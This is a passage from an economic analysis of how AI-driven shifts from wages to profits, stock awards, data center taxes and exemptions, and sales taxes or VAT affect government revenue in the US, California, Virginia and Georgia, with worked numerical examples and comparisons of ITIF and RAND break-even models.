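| All AI capital income | 19% | Assumption: half is normal return on new investment, half is everything else |
| After evasion | 15% | Assumption |

The rate on new equipment is low because companies can expense it. Profit from assets that companies have already deducted, or profit above the normal return, is taxed at the full corporate rate and then again through the tax on shareholders. The combined rate is 1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) = 0.28, the same calculation that gives the $28.11 in the first table. A 10 percent average rate on new investment implies that nearly three-quarters of that investment is equipment.

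The result depends most on the assumed even split between normal and above-normal returns. Rosenthal and Mucciolo cite research by Power and Frerick, who found that above-normal returns grew from 60 percent of the corporate tax base in 1992 to about 75 percent in 2013. If three-quarters of AI capital income were above normal, the final rate would be about 19 percent instead of 15. If competition between AI developers reduced that share to a quarter, the rate would be about 11 percent.

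The 28 percent is probably too high, because it is calculated as if every shareholder were a taxable American household. Dynan and colleagues assume the income goes to the richest fifth of American households, but those households also own shares through retirement accounts. The final rate falls to about 13 percent when the calculation uses the actual owners of listed stock and the roughly $23 total for a company that keeps its profit.

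The cut for evasion, about a fifth of the tax, looks large because brokers report dividends and share sales to the IRS, which makes them hard to hide. The cut is easier to defend as a rough allowance for profit shifting and other legal avoidance, which the earlier steps leave out. Without the cut, the rate would be 19 percent.

None of these changes brings the rate near the 25.9 percent that Dynan and colleagues apply when AI's gains go to both the capital and the labor of the top fifth of households. Because of this gap, a much larger AI boom that enriches only capital owners reduces federal debt in their projections no more than a smaller one whose gains also reach workers. The gap is wider for an extra dollar of a top earner's salary, which is taxed at about 40 percent, because the 25.9 percent is an average over these households' total income.

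### Shares as pay

Stock awards at technology companies are often restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares in installments. When an installment is handed over, or "vests," the employee owes tax on its full value that day as if it were cash wages. The employer must withhold income tax and the employee's share of payroll tax, and pay its own share of payroll tax, according to The Tax Adviser. Any later increase in the shares' value is a capital gain.

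When a stock award vests, the company deducts the same value that the employee is taxed on, so a rising share price changes both tax bills. Suppose an award is worth $100 more when it vests than when the company promised it. An employee in the top bracket owes $39.35 of income tax and Medicare tax on the extra $100, and the company owes another $1.45 of Medicare tax. The company's deduction rises by $101.45, which cuts its corporate tax by $21.30. Since individual and payroll taxes rise by $40.80, the Treasury gains $19.50 overall. If the company has no taxable profit, the Treasury collects the $40.80 now and loses the $21.30 only when the company has enough profit to use its losses.

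An investor who held the same shares through the same $100 rise would owe no tax on it that year. A rising share price therefore brings in revenue quickly when employees are receiving stock, but slowly or never when investors are holding it.

Nearly 40 percent of the proceeds from Alphabet's planned $80 billion share sale, or close to $32 billion, would go toward taxes on employees' stock awards, according to The Information. Alphabet keeps some of the shares employees have earned and pays their tax in cash, so a higher share price raises both the cash it needs and the tax governments collect.

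These awards may partly explain why federal taxes paid mainly by individuals beat CBO's forecast by $100 billion or more in fiscal 2026, while corporate tax fell short. The federal figures don't separate stock awards from other pay, but California officials have estimated them.

### California's AI windfall

California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 percent, and Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple and Meta are based there. Stock awards at the state's technology companies account for about 10 percent of the income tax that employers withhold for the state, or roughly $10 billion a year, according to a December 2025 analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. Stock awards made up more than a quarter of the growth in withholding in the third quarter of 2025.

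The office suspects that the stock market also drives much of the rest of the growth in withholding. Withholding on other pay was growing about 8 percent a year at that time, although the number of jobs was flat and total pay was up only about 2 percent. The same gap appeared in 2026. October withholding was 11 percent higher than a year earlier, but payroll employment had grown by only about 7,000 since January in a state of nearly 40 million people, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026).

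Capital gains have grown even faster than stock pay. Californians realized $131 billion of gains in 2023 and an estimated $287 billion in 2025, according to the State of California's *Revenue Estimates* (2026), published with the governor's revised budget in May. The 2025 total equals 8 percent of personal income in the state. In the past 30 years, the share has been that high only during the dot-com boom, the housing bubble of the mid-2000s and the pandemic.

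California raised its revenue forecast twice, by a total of about $50 billion. In January it added $21.2 billion for capital gains and $13.3 billion for withholding. In May it added $13.5 billion for gains and related income and $2.2 billion for stock pay.

By contrast, California cut its May forecast for corporation tax by $1.6 billion, excluding a levy that partnerships and similar businesses choose to pay on their owners' behalf. The main reason was that companies' taxable profit fell 2 percent in 2024, a year when capital gains rose 58 percent. The state doesn't follow the federal rule on expensing equipment, so purchases of AI servers explain less of this weakness than they do of the fall in federal receipts. Larger deductions for stock awards are a plausible cause, though the state's forecasters did not mention them.

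California depends much more on taxes on its residents' shares than on taxes on its companies' profits. Personal income tax revenue rose from $131.3 billion in the 2024–25 fiscal year to an estimated $152.4 billion in 2025–26, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026). The office expected it to fall to $141.1 billion by 2027–28, while corporation tax revenue stayed flat at about $45 billion.

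California's May forecast left out revenue from possible stock market listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI because the dates and prices were uncertain. All three have large workforces in the state, and if they list, some employees could owe tax on years of accumulated stock awards at once. The state also noted that private companies increasingly let employees sell shares before a listing, so there may be less to tax when they list.

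### What happens when share prices fall

Tax receipts from capital gains rise and fall much more than share prices do. If an investor paid $60 for a share now worth $100, her gain is $40. A 20 percent fall in the price, to $80, halves her gain to $20. She may also decide not to sell, and if she has losses on other shares, she can subtract them from her gains this year and in later years.

Federal tax on capital gains fell from about $127 billion for 2000 to $66 billion for 2001 and $49 billion for 2002, after the dot-com bubble burst. The tax fell by nearly half in 2001 even though the S&P 500 fell only 13 percent that year and Congress did not cut the tax rate on gains until 2003. The two-year drop of $78 billion equaled nearly 4 percent of all federal revenue in 2000.

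California had a similar experience more recently. Its residents realized a record $349 billion of capital gains in 2021 but only $131 billion in 2023, a fall of more than 60 percent, even though the S&P 500 ended both years at almost exactly the same level. A budget that relies on the stock market can therefore suffer badly if the market does not rise for two years.

California officials have been warning about AI shares for more than a year. In November 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) wrote that the market might be overheated. CalTax (2025), a taxpayers' association, quotes the office as calling the dot-com era the state's most salient example. Share prices and tax receipts then kept rising. In November 2026, the office wrote in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) that the boom "appears to be a speculative bubble." Technology shares in the Nasdaq-100 index had risen more than 150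 percent since late 2022.

The office now plans for a fall, so its main forecast is deliberately weaker than recent tax collections suggest. It shows a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28, which would grow to $15 billion a year by 2028–29, according to Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*. If the market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027, the annual deficit would reach $35 billion, more than the state's reserves could cover.

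A crash would therefore add about $20 billion a year to California's deficit. Revenue would probably fall by more than that, but the state constitution ties much of school funding to tax receipts, so lower school spending would offset part of the loss. The governor's forecasters had estimated in May that a market fall of more than 20 percent would cost the state $15 billion to $20 billion over their budget period, even without a recession.

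Yu reports that the California budget Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to health care. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January 2027, will have to decide how much revenue from the boom to count on.

California's revenue could exceed the Legislative Analyst's main scenario. The state's main taxes had brought in $7.7 billion more than forecast since April (Sisney 2026, *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*). If receipts kept beating the forecast at that pace, the state would by mid-2028 have about $30 billion more than its June budget assumed, compared with $11 billion more in the main scenario. But Sisney warns that revenue could also come in billions below that scenario. In the week before he wrote, the S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent, from 7,562 to 6,910, then regained about half of the loss within days.

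## Sales taxes, VAT and local taxes on the AI boom

Governments tax income again, through sales taxes or VAT, when people spend it. A shift from wages to profits can reduce this revenue, because workers spend most of their pay within the year and shareholders save more of what they receive. American states and counties also collect sales and property taxes on AI data centers, although many states have waived the sales tax.

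### Spending from wages and from profits

The table follows $100 of after-tax income in a country with a 20 percent VAT on everything and in an American state with a 7 percent sales tax on two-fifths of what people buy. The calculation is based on workers spending 90 percent of their take-home pay within a year and shareholders spending 40 percent of their after-tax profit. The spending rates and the two-fifths share are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

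| Who receives the $100 | Spent within the year, including tax ($) | VAT collected ($) | State sales tax collected ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 90 | 15.00 | 2.36 |
| Shareholder | 40 | 6.67 | 1.05 |

Moving the $100 from the worker to the shareholder costs the VAT country $8.33 in the first year and the American state $1.31. If shareholders spent 70 percent of the money, the VAT country would lose only $3.33. Spending varies a lot between shareholders. A retired couple may spend all their dividends, while a founder worth $10 billion spends almost none of his gains.

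Some of this tax is only delayed. If the shareholder had spent the $60 immediately instead of saving it, the government would have collected $10 of VAT. If she invests it at 7 percent and spends it after ten years, she has $118 (ignoring tax on the return), and the government collects $19.67. A government that borrowed the missing $10 at 4 percent would owe $14.80 by then, so it would gain $4.87 from the delay.

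But owners may never spend the money, or may spend it in another country, as most foreign shareholders do. Companies also use much of their profit to buy servers, and a VAT system refunds the tax on those.

### AI services under VAT

A French household pays €24 for an AI subscription priced at €20 before tax, and the French government receives the €4 of VAT. The European Union applies the VAT of the customer's country to digital services, so an American seller owes it even without an office in France.

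A French manufacturer that buys the same service from abroad records the VAT on its own return and deducts the same amount, so it pays no net VAT. Korinek and Lockwood argue that any new tax on AI should work the same way, covering consumer chatbots but not AI that businesses use in manufacturing or research, because otherwise tax would build up at each stage of production.

Banks, insurers and hospitals are the main exception, because they generally charge no VAT on their core services and so can't reclaim the VAT on what they buy. In the earlier example, a company replaced a €50,000 clerk with a €30,000 foreign AI service, and the government got back about 30 percent of the revenue it lost. If the company is an insurer, it also pays €6,000 of VAT on the service. This reduces its profit and its owners' spending, but the government still recovers about 47 percent. Wages carry no VAT, so insurers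 also have a reason to keep the clerk or build the software themselves.

Free services carry no VAT because they have no price. If a million people each cancel a €10-a-month translation service and use a free chatbot instead, the government loses €24 million of VAT a year, at least until those people spend the money on something else. Advertising in the chatbot doesn't directly replace that revenue, since advertisers reclaim the VAT they pay. Italy's tax authority has argued that people pay for free social media accounts with their data, and in 2025 it claimed VAT from Meta, X and LinkedIn on that basis.

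### Sales tax in Texas and Florida

American states designed their sales taxes for goods sold in shops, and many still don't tax most services or software delivered over the internet. Texas and Florida have no personal income tax and rely heavily on sales tax, but their rules for taxing software differ.

Texas classifies software used over the internet as data processing and taxes 80 percent of the price. At the state's 6.25 percent rate, a $20 AI subscription carries $1 of tax, plus any local tax. Florida generally doesn't apply its 6 percent sales tax to such software, so the same subscription carries no tax. If a Florida subscriber spends $20 less on taxable goods to pay for it, the state loses $1.20 in sales tax.

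Texas also charges sales tax to business buyers and doesn't refund it. A Texas company that replaces a $50,000 clerk with a $30,000 AI service owes the state $1,500 in sales tax. The clerk took home about $42,000 and, on the spending assumptions above, paid the state about $900 in sales tax. Texas therefore collects more sales tax after the switch even if she never works again, although she may need state services and the federal government loses far more than Texas gains. The drawback is that taxes can pile up, as Korinek and Lockwood warn. If the company raises its prices to cover the $1,500, its customers may pay sales tax on that too.

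### Falling prices

VAT and sales tax are percentages of a price, so a lower price brings in less tax unless people buy enough extra to make up for it. For example, households might buy 100 hours of language lessons at $50 an hour, which raises $1,000 at a 20 percent rate. If an AI tutor cuts the price to $20 and they buy twice as many hours, revenue falls to $800. They would have to buy 250 hours to keep revenue the same.

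The households also have $1,200 left over. In a country that taxes nearly all consumption, spending it brings in the missing $200 of tax. In an American state, they may spend it on rent or health care, which are mostly exempt from sales tax, and the state recovers no revenue.

Across the whole economy, the effect of falling AI prices on tax revenue depends on the central bank. Most central banks try to keep average prices rising by about 2 percent a year. If they succeed while AI services get cheaper, other prices must rise faster, and total spending in dollars keeps growing. Falling AI prices would then mostly change which purchases bring in the revenue. If average prices fell instead, revenue in dollars could stagnate, and government debt, which is fixed in dollars, would be harder to repay.

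### What data centers pay in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's highest concentration of data centers. The county taxes buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value and general business equipment, including servers, at $4.15, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Servers are also expensive for the space they take up, so a small area produces a lot of tax. Data centers supplied 38 percent of the county's general fund revenue from less than 3 percent of its land, according to slides by the county's economic development chief, Rizer (2025).

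Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centers this year, according to Sowers (2026) in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*. *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a presentation by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts data centers' share of local taxes at 45 percent and their share of the growth in those taxes at 69 percent. The county's general fund also includes revenue other than local taxes.

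Residents have had much of the benefit. At the fiscal 2012 real property rate of $1.285 per $100, the owner of an $800,000 house would pay $3,840 a year more than she does now. Her bill has fallen by less than that, if at all, because house prices have risen. The average homeowner's bill was due to go up by about $141 this year.

The revenue depends on operators continuing to buy servers, because the county lowers a server's taxable value as it ages. Suppose the county values a server at half its cost in the first year and 10 points less each year after that, and the operator scraps it after five years. The operator then pays 6.2 percent of the server's cost in property tax over its life. Operators that buy $1 billion of servers every year would pay about $62 million a year. If they stopped buying, the tax would fall by a third the next year and reach zero in the fifth year.

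Operators normally replace old servers, so a halt to new building wouldn't cause that collapse. But revenue would stop growing, and it would fall if companies kept their servers longer, as some already do. In Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), residents complain about power and water use and about living next to the buildings. One retired teacher said she would pay up to $1,500 a year more in property tax to stop them.

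In 2023, Loudoun created a stabilization fund with a target of 10 percent of the county's annual data center revenue, or about five weeks' worth. The proposed fiscal 2026 budget would have brought the fund to $127.7 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. A fund of the target size can absorb a bad forecast, which the county's chief assessor describes as its purpose, but not a lasting decline in revenue.

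Neighboring Prince William County is also becoming dependent on data center taxes. Its supervisors raised the tax on computer equipment to $4.50 per $100 in April, and data centers pay more than $550 million a year in this tax, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026).

### What the sales tax exemptions cost

More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Georgia's exemption cost the state $474.2 million in fiscal 2025, not counting the local sales tax that counties and cities gave up, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The state's cost was $18 million in 2018 and is projected to reach $867 million in 2030, according to the full study by Justice and Shepherd (2025) of the University of Georgia.

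The study estimates that 70 percent of Georgia's data centers would have been built without the exemption. The other 30 percent brought in $41.5 million of state tax in 2025, or about 9 cents for each dollar of the $474.2 million the state gave up. The study reports a net loss of $432.6 million.

That overstates what Georgia would gain by repealing the exemption, because the 30 percent would not be there to tax. The state would collect 70 percent of the $474.2 million, or about $332 million, and lose the $41.5 million, for a net gain of about $290 million a year.

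The auditors' first version credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent ones. GPB (2026), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that they corrected these numbers to 8,505 and 1,641, with no explanation for the error. The new numbers are 30 percent of the old ones, so the first version probably counted every data center as a result of the exemption.

Justice and Shepherd also give the case for keeping it. They estimate that each dollar of lost tax produces $2.86 of income in Georgia, compared with $1.32 if the state collects the dollar and spends it on public services. They add that a repeal could deter companies planning large sites with several buildings. But the $2.86 goes to businesses and workers, and very little of it returns to the state budget.

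Local governments do better than the state, which bears most of the cost of the exemption while counties and school districts receive most of the new revenue. The study's typical complex in metropolitan Atlanta is worth more than $2 billion and pays $27.8 million a year in property tax, after local tax breaks of $5.9 million.

### Virginia's break-even point

Data center operators in Virginia reported saving $1.94 billion through the state's sales and use tax exemption in fiscal 2025, on $33.2 billion of equipment and software, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Those figures are unaudited. The operators had 9,395 employees, so the exemption cost about $207,000 per job that year.

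The department still concludes that the exemption pays for itself. The exemption cost $3.23 billion over fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the department expects the data centers to generate $5.35 billion in state and local tax over the five years after each year's investment, or 1.7 times as much. However, that figure includes tax from every data center in the program, including any that would have been built without the exemption.

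By the department's own figures, Virginia would collect both amounts, $8.58 billion in total, if it had no exemption and all the data centers still came. It would match the $5.35 billion if 62 percent of them came. The exemption therefore raises revenue only if it is the reason for more than 38 percent of the data centers. For the state's own budget, the threshold is nearer 60 percent, because local governments receive two-thirds of the revenue.

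Virginia assumes that 90 percent of the data center investment receiving its tax break would not have come without it, a figure from a 2019 review by the state legislature's audit commission. Georgia's earlier evaluation borrowed the same figure, but Justice and Shepherd replaced it with 30 percent once they had data on data centers in every state. Their method is better, but their result is for Georgia and may not apply to Virginia. Northern Virginia has dense fiber networks and an established industry, so many companies would probably go there without a tax break, but the state competes with neighbors that offer one.

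The exemption also costs far more than lawmakers expected. When they renewed it in 2016, its forecast cost for fiscal 2021 was $56.6 million, according to the Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia advocacy group. The group says the cost is now 900 times that, but the current cost of $1.9 billion is about 34 times the forecast. It also cites the audit commission's finding that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit.

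A more general argument for exemptions is that a well-designed consumption tax shouldn't apply to business equipment. A VAT country would refund the tax on those servers. But many other Virginia businesses pay sales tax on their computers, so the exemption favors one industry. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresianu (2026) of the Tax Foundation oppose both new taxes on AI and carve-outs for data centers.

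Virginia's legislature considered ending the exemption this year but kept it and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The tax runs from July 2026 to June 2028 and can raise at most $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. Loudoun Chamber, the local business association, objects that the tax singles out one successful industry. A legislative committee has until December 15 to recommend other ways of raising money from data centers.

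A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock owes about $9.6 million a year under the new tax. Unlike Loudoun's equipment tax, this tax doesn't fall as the servers lose value.

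## What happens to revenue when income moves from wages to profits

Governments tax wages more heavily than profits on average, so when income moves from wages to profits they collect less from each dollar of GDP. If AI also makes GDP grow, they collect more dollars. A simple formula combines the two effects:

revenue = GDP × [capital rate + (labor rate − capital rate) × labor share]

The formula uses effective tax rates on capital income and labor income. It applies the capital rate to all of GDP, then adds the difference between the labor and capital rates on the part that goes to workers.

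### Working through the formula

Suppose labor income is taxed at 26 percent, capital income is taxed at 15 percent and workers receive 55 percent of GDP. The labor rate is realistic for the United States, where federal taxes on labor raised about $3.9 trillion in 2025, roughly a quarter of what employers spent on pay and benefits. The capital rate is the one Dynan and colleagues assume for income from AI.

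If GDP is $100, workers earn $55 and pay $14.30 in tax, and owners earn $45 and pay $6.75, so revenue is $21.05. If AI then raises GDP to $110 and the labor share falls to 50 percent, workers still earn $55, and all of the growth goes to owners, who pay $1.50 in tax on their extra $10. Revenue rises 7.1 percent, to $22.55. It would have risen 10 percent if the labor share had stayed the same.

Each dollar that moves from wages to profits reduces tax revenue by 11 cents. The $1.50 gain in revenue would disappear if workers lost $13.64 of their $55, which would leave them with about 38 percent of the $110.

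The formula overstates the level of federal revenue, which is about 17 percent of GDP. One reason is that it treats all non-wage GDP as taxable, including depreciation and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. If revenue started at $17, the extra $1.50 would be a rise of almost 9 percent. The break-even share would still be 38 percent, because it depends only on the tax rates and the change in income.

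The result is very sensitive to the capital rate. The table repeats the example with other rates.

| Labor rate | Capital rate | Basis for the capital rate | Revenue growth if the share falls to 50% | Share at which revenue stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | An estimate for equipment and software | 3.1% | 48% |
| 26% | 15% | Dynan and colleagues' final rate | 7.1% | 38% |
| 26% | 19% | The same, without the cut for evasion | 8.3% | 25% |
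| 26% | 28% | Economic rent, with taxable American shareholders | 10.4% | None |

The first row uses an estimate by the economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, which Michel quotes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* to argue against new taxes on AI. In the last row, the government gains when income moves to profits. AI profits will probably be a mixture of rent and normal returns, so the actual effect is likely to lie between the two extremes.

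The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) denies both that labor's share has fallen and that the tax code favors capital. If wages and profits were taxed at the same rate, labor's share would not affect revenue. The rates are nearly equal for a top earner's salary and dividends, as the section on shareholders showed, but not for profit that a company keeps or pays to a pension fund.

The formula also leaves out taxes on capital gains, which are not part of GDP. In the 1990s they were the biggest reason revenue rose, according to research described by Fortune (2026). Revenue can therefore grow faster than the formula predicts while share prices rise, and more slowly after a crash.

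### Three ways to measure a fall in revenue

People who disagree about AI and the tax base are often measuring different things, because revenue can fall in dollars, as a share of GDP, or relative to government spending.

In the main example, revenue rises from $21.05 to $22.55 but falls from 21.05 to 20.5 percent of GDP. In an economy the size of the United States, about $32 trillion, that drop equals roughly $175 billion a year.

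Whether the deficit grows depends on spending. Suppose the government spends $28 and borrows the $6.95 that taxes don't cover. The deficit grows to $8.25 if spending also rises by 10 percent, to $30.80, and shrinks to $5.45 if spending stays at $28. The deficit stays the same in dollars if spending rises by 5.4 percent.

Some spending grows more slowly than GDP. The law ties the benefits of people who have already retired to prices instead of wages, so a productivity boom doesn't raise their Social Security checks, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner explain in World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. Under CBO's methods, projected spending on other benefit programs also grows more slowly than GDP. But a Brookings working paper warns that if fewer people worked, more would claim income support, and that interest rates could rise.

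The budget does not need revenue to grow as fast as GDP, but it needs much more than constant dollar revenue. The Yale Budget Lab projects that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That gain is large in dollars but equals only about 11 percent of the fiscal 2026 deficit.

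### ITIF's break-even model

ITIF uses the dollar test to argue that AI won't destroy the tax base. It finds that the labor share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before federal revenue declined.

ITIF starts with 2023 GDP and assumes that revenue is about 17 percent of GDP, or $4.7 trillion. It then assumes that GDP grows about 4.5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, its average rate from 2004 to 2024. If GDP rises from $100 to $104.50, revenue rises from $17 to $17.77.

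If workers received 57 percent of the larger economy, they would earn $59.57. ITIF assumes a 17 percent tax on labor income, so their income has to be $4.50 lower to cancel the extra 77 cents of revenue. That leaves them $55.07, or 52.7 percent of GDP. ITIF lowers the share one whole point at a time, so it reports 52. Using the same method, ITIF finds that the share would have to fall to about 21 percent by the tenth year to keep revenue below its starting level.

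The model has two errors, one that exaggerates the revenue loss and one that understates it. It treats the $4.50 that workers lose as untaxed, although that money becomes someone else's income. But its 17 percent labor rate seems to come from an OECD figure for a single worker on an average wage, which includes income tax but not payroll taxes. With tax rates of 26 percent on labor income and 15 percent on profits, the labor share would have to fall further than ITIF says, to about 49 percent. With rates of 25 and 5 percent, it would have to fall only to 53.5 percent.

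A drop of several percentage points in labor's share of income in one year would be far faster than anything so far. The share was a little under one point lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

Revenue could grow even in much more extreme cases. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe a scenario in which labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. With tax rates of 26 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income, revenue per dollar of GDP would fall by 7.6 percent, and one year of that growth would more than offset the fall. With rates of 25 and 5 percent, offsetting it would take less than a year and a half.

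ITIF is therefore right that a falling labor share alone is unlikely to reduce revenue in dollars. But part of the 4.5 percent growth is inflation, which also raises the government's costs, so a budget should compare revenue with last year's after adjusting for inflation. If prices rise 2 percent a year, a fall in the labor share of more than 2.4 points would reduce what the revenue can buy, while it would take more than 4.3 points to reduce revenue in dollars.

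The gap grows over time. Suppose the labor share falls by one percentage point a year for ten years, to 47 percent. In ITIF's own model, revenue still rises by 40 percent over the decade. But if government spending has grown as fast as GDP, revenue is 10 percent lower than it needs to be to keep up, a shortfall of about $730 billion a year.

### RAND's four scenarios

The formula treats GDP and the labor share as separate inputs, but job losses can also reduce GDP. Price and Suresh of RAND simulate federal revenue in four scenarios, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at a monopoly price or at roughly what it costs to run. They consider a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and a hypothetical case in which it replaces all human labor.

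Some researchers conclude that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the lost taxes on labor unless Congress raised the corporate rate significantly. If a few companies control AI, most of the replaced workers' pay becomes profit, which the government can tax, though at a lower rate than wages. If AI is cheap and widely available, new competitors can use it to undercut existing businesses, and much of that profit never appears.

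The table gives a rough calculation of how much these two conditions matter. It assumes that AI displaces a tenth of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers spent on labor in 2025, that the 15 percent capital rate applies, and that the job losses are spread evenly across pay levels. The figures do not come from RAND's model, which estimates income, payroll and corporate taxes separately.

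| Scenario | Tax on labor ($ billion a year) | Tax on profits ($ billion a year) | Total ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers find equally paid jobs, monopoly pricing | 0 | +225 | +225 |
| Workers find equally paid jobs, AI sold at cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No new jobs, monopoly pricing | −390 | +225 | −165 |
| No new jobs, AI sold at cost | −390 | 0 | −390 |

If AI replaced all labor and nobody found new work, the losses would be ten times as large. The government would lose $1.65 trillion a year, nearly a third of its 2025 revenue, if AI were sold at monopoly prices, and $3.9 trillion, about three-quarters of that revenue, if AI were sold at cost.

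The last scenario could be worse than the table shows, because the companies that AI undercuts already pay corporate tax. Price and Suresh also warn that falling prices could shrink GDP in dollars even if the economy produced as much as before. This is the main way that revenue could fall in dollars, and ITIF's model leaves it out because it is built on steady growth. The Federal Reserve would try to prevent the fall in prices, as it does in any slump.

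The first two rows describe the economy after workers have found new jobs. Price and Suresh think the transition would be a fiscal shock as large as a recession even if the new jobs paid about as well. The comparison is reasonable if the job losses come quickly. US unemployment peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. If a tenth of workers spent six months unemployed, the government would lose about $195 billion in tax and pay more in unemployment benefits.

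The concern about lost tax revenue is less convincing if job losses are gradual. In RAND's follow-up brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Price, Martineau and Wenger (2026) put displacement at 10 to 15 percent of working hours over 15 years. If 10 percent of workers were displaced evenly over that period and each spent six months unemployed, the lost tax would be only about $13 billion a year.

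The two RAND publications also differ on how much revenue is at stake. The August report uses the 84 percent figure discussed in the first section, while the November brief uses two-thirds, slightly below that section's estimate of 70 to 75 percent.

### When displaced workers stop spending

Workers who lose their income also buy less, which hurts other businesses. Price and Suresh expect this to reduce federal and state revenue further. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might automate too much anyway.

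Suppose ten similar companies share a market. One replaces a worker and saves $60,000 a year, and the worker cuts her spending on that market's products by $40,000. The company loses only about a tenth of those sales, or $4,000, so the layoff looks profitable. If all ten companies do the same, each saves $60,000 but loses $40,000 of sales. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, layoffs can go far enough to leave the owners worse off as well as the workers.

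Taxable profits would then rise by less than wages fell, so the profit column in the table would be too high. The paper's model is theoretical and depends on displaced workers not finding new income quickly. The paper cites some evidence that the job losses have started. In the first nine months of 2026, American employers attributed about a fifth of the job cuts they announced to AI, more than to any other cause. Announcements are weak evidence, though, because some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons, as Oxford Economics suspected.

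### Why the corporate tax rate would have to double

Price and Suresh say corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. Doubling the 21 percent federal rate would bring it to 42 percent, close to the 40 percent the government collects when a company spends another $100 on a highly paid executive.

The corporate rate would need to rise less to match the tax on other workers. The government collects about 35 percent of an extra $100 spent on a worker who earns $80,000. Shareholders also pay tax on profits, on average about 2.5 percent of what a listed company keeps after corporate tax. With that tax included, a corporate rate of about 39 percent would match the tax on the executive, and about 33 percent would match the tax on the worker. The federal corporate rate was 35 percent until 2018.

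A second comparison supports the claim. Companies actually pay about 12 percent of their profits in tax, while the average tax on labor is about 26 percent. But doubling the statutory corporate tax rate might not double receipts, because companies could deduct their investments at the higher rate and would have more reason to move profits abroad.

### Why losing highly paid jobs costs more

Income tax rates rise with income, so a highly paid job brings in much more income tax than several modestly paid jobs with the same total pay. The table compares two single people in 2026 who take the standard deduction and have no other income. The payroll taxes include the employer's share.

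| | Office worker ($) | Software developer ($) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 80,000 | 300,000 | 3.8 |
| Income tax | 8,770 | 68,130 | 7.8 |
| Social Security tax | 9,920 | 22,880 | 2.3 |
| Medicare tax | 2,320 | 9,600 | 4.1 |
| Total federal tax | 21,010 | 100,610 | 4.8 |

Suppose AI replaces both the office worker and the developer, neither finds another job, and their employers' entire savings become profit taxed at 15 percent. The government recovers $12,900 (61 percent) of the $21,010 it lost on the office worker and $47,400 (47 percent) of the $100,610 it lost on the developer. Its net loss on the developer is almost seven times its net loss on the office worker, although the developer earned less than four times as much.

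If the developer finds another job at $80,000, her pay falls by 73 percent and her federal taxes fall by 79 percent. This loss would not show up in unemployment measures.

Price, Martineau and Wenger expect AI to most affect highly paid people such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. If all the displaced pay in the 10 percent scenario came from workers taxed like the developer, the government would lose about $480 billion in labor taxes instead of $390 billion. With monopoly pricing and no new jobs, the net loss would rise from $165 billion to about $255 billion.

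### Pension and health funds that depend on wages

Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance are financed mainly by payroll taxes, which go into separate trust funds. Corporate tax goes into the general budget. A shift from wages to profits can therefore leave the trust funds short of money even when total federal revenue is growing.

In the first example in this section, GDP grows by 10 percent and the labor share falls to 50 percent. Total revenue rises by 7.1 percent, but payroll tax revenue doesn't rise because workers earn $55 both before and after.

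A fund that already pays out more than it collects is especially vulnerable to a fall in taxable wages. Social Security, for example, has roughly $2.7 trillion in reserves, collects $1.3 trillion a year and pays $1.64 trillion in benefits. If those amounts stay the same and the reserves earn no interest, the reserves last about eight years. If taxable wages fall by 10 percent, the fund collects $130 billion less each year, and the reserves run out in less than six years.

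Once Social Security's reserves are gone, the law allows it to pay only what it collects. In this example, benefits would fall by 21 percent with the original wages and by 29 percent with the lower wages.

A discussion paper summarized by Altiorem, a library of finance research, estimates that job losses from AI could exhaust Social Security's $2.72 trillion of reserves up to 3.8 years before 2034. Its most severe scenario has 20 percent unemployment. A 20 percent fall in wages exhausts the simplified fund 3.4 years sooner, so the estimate is plausible for job losses of that size.

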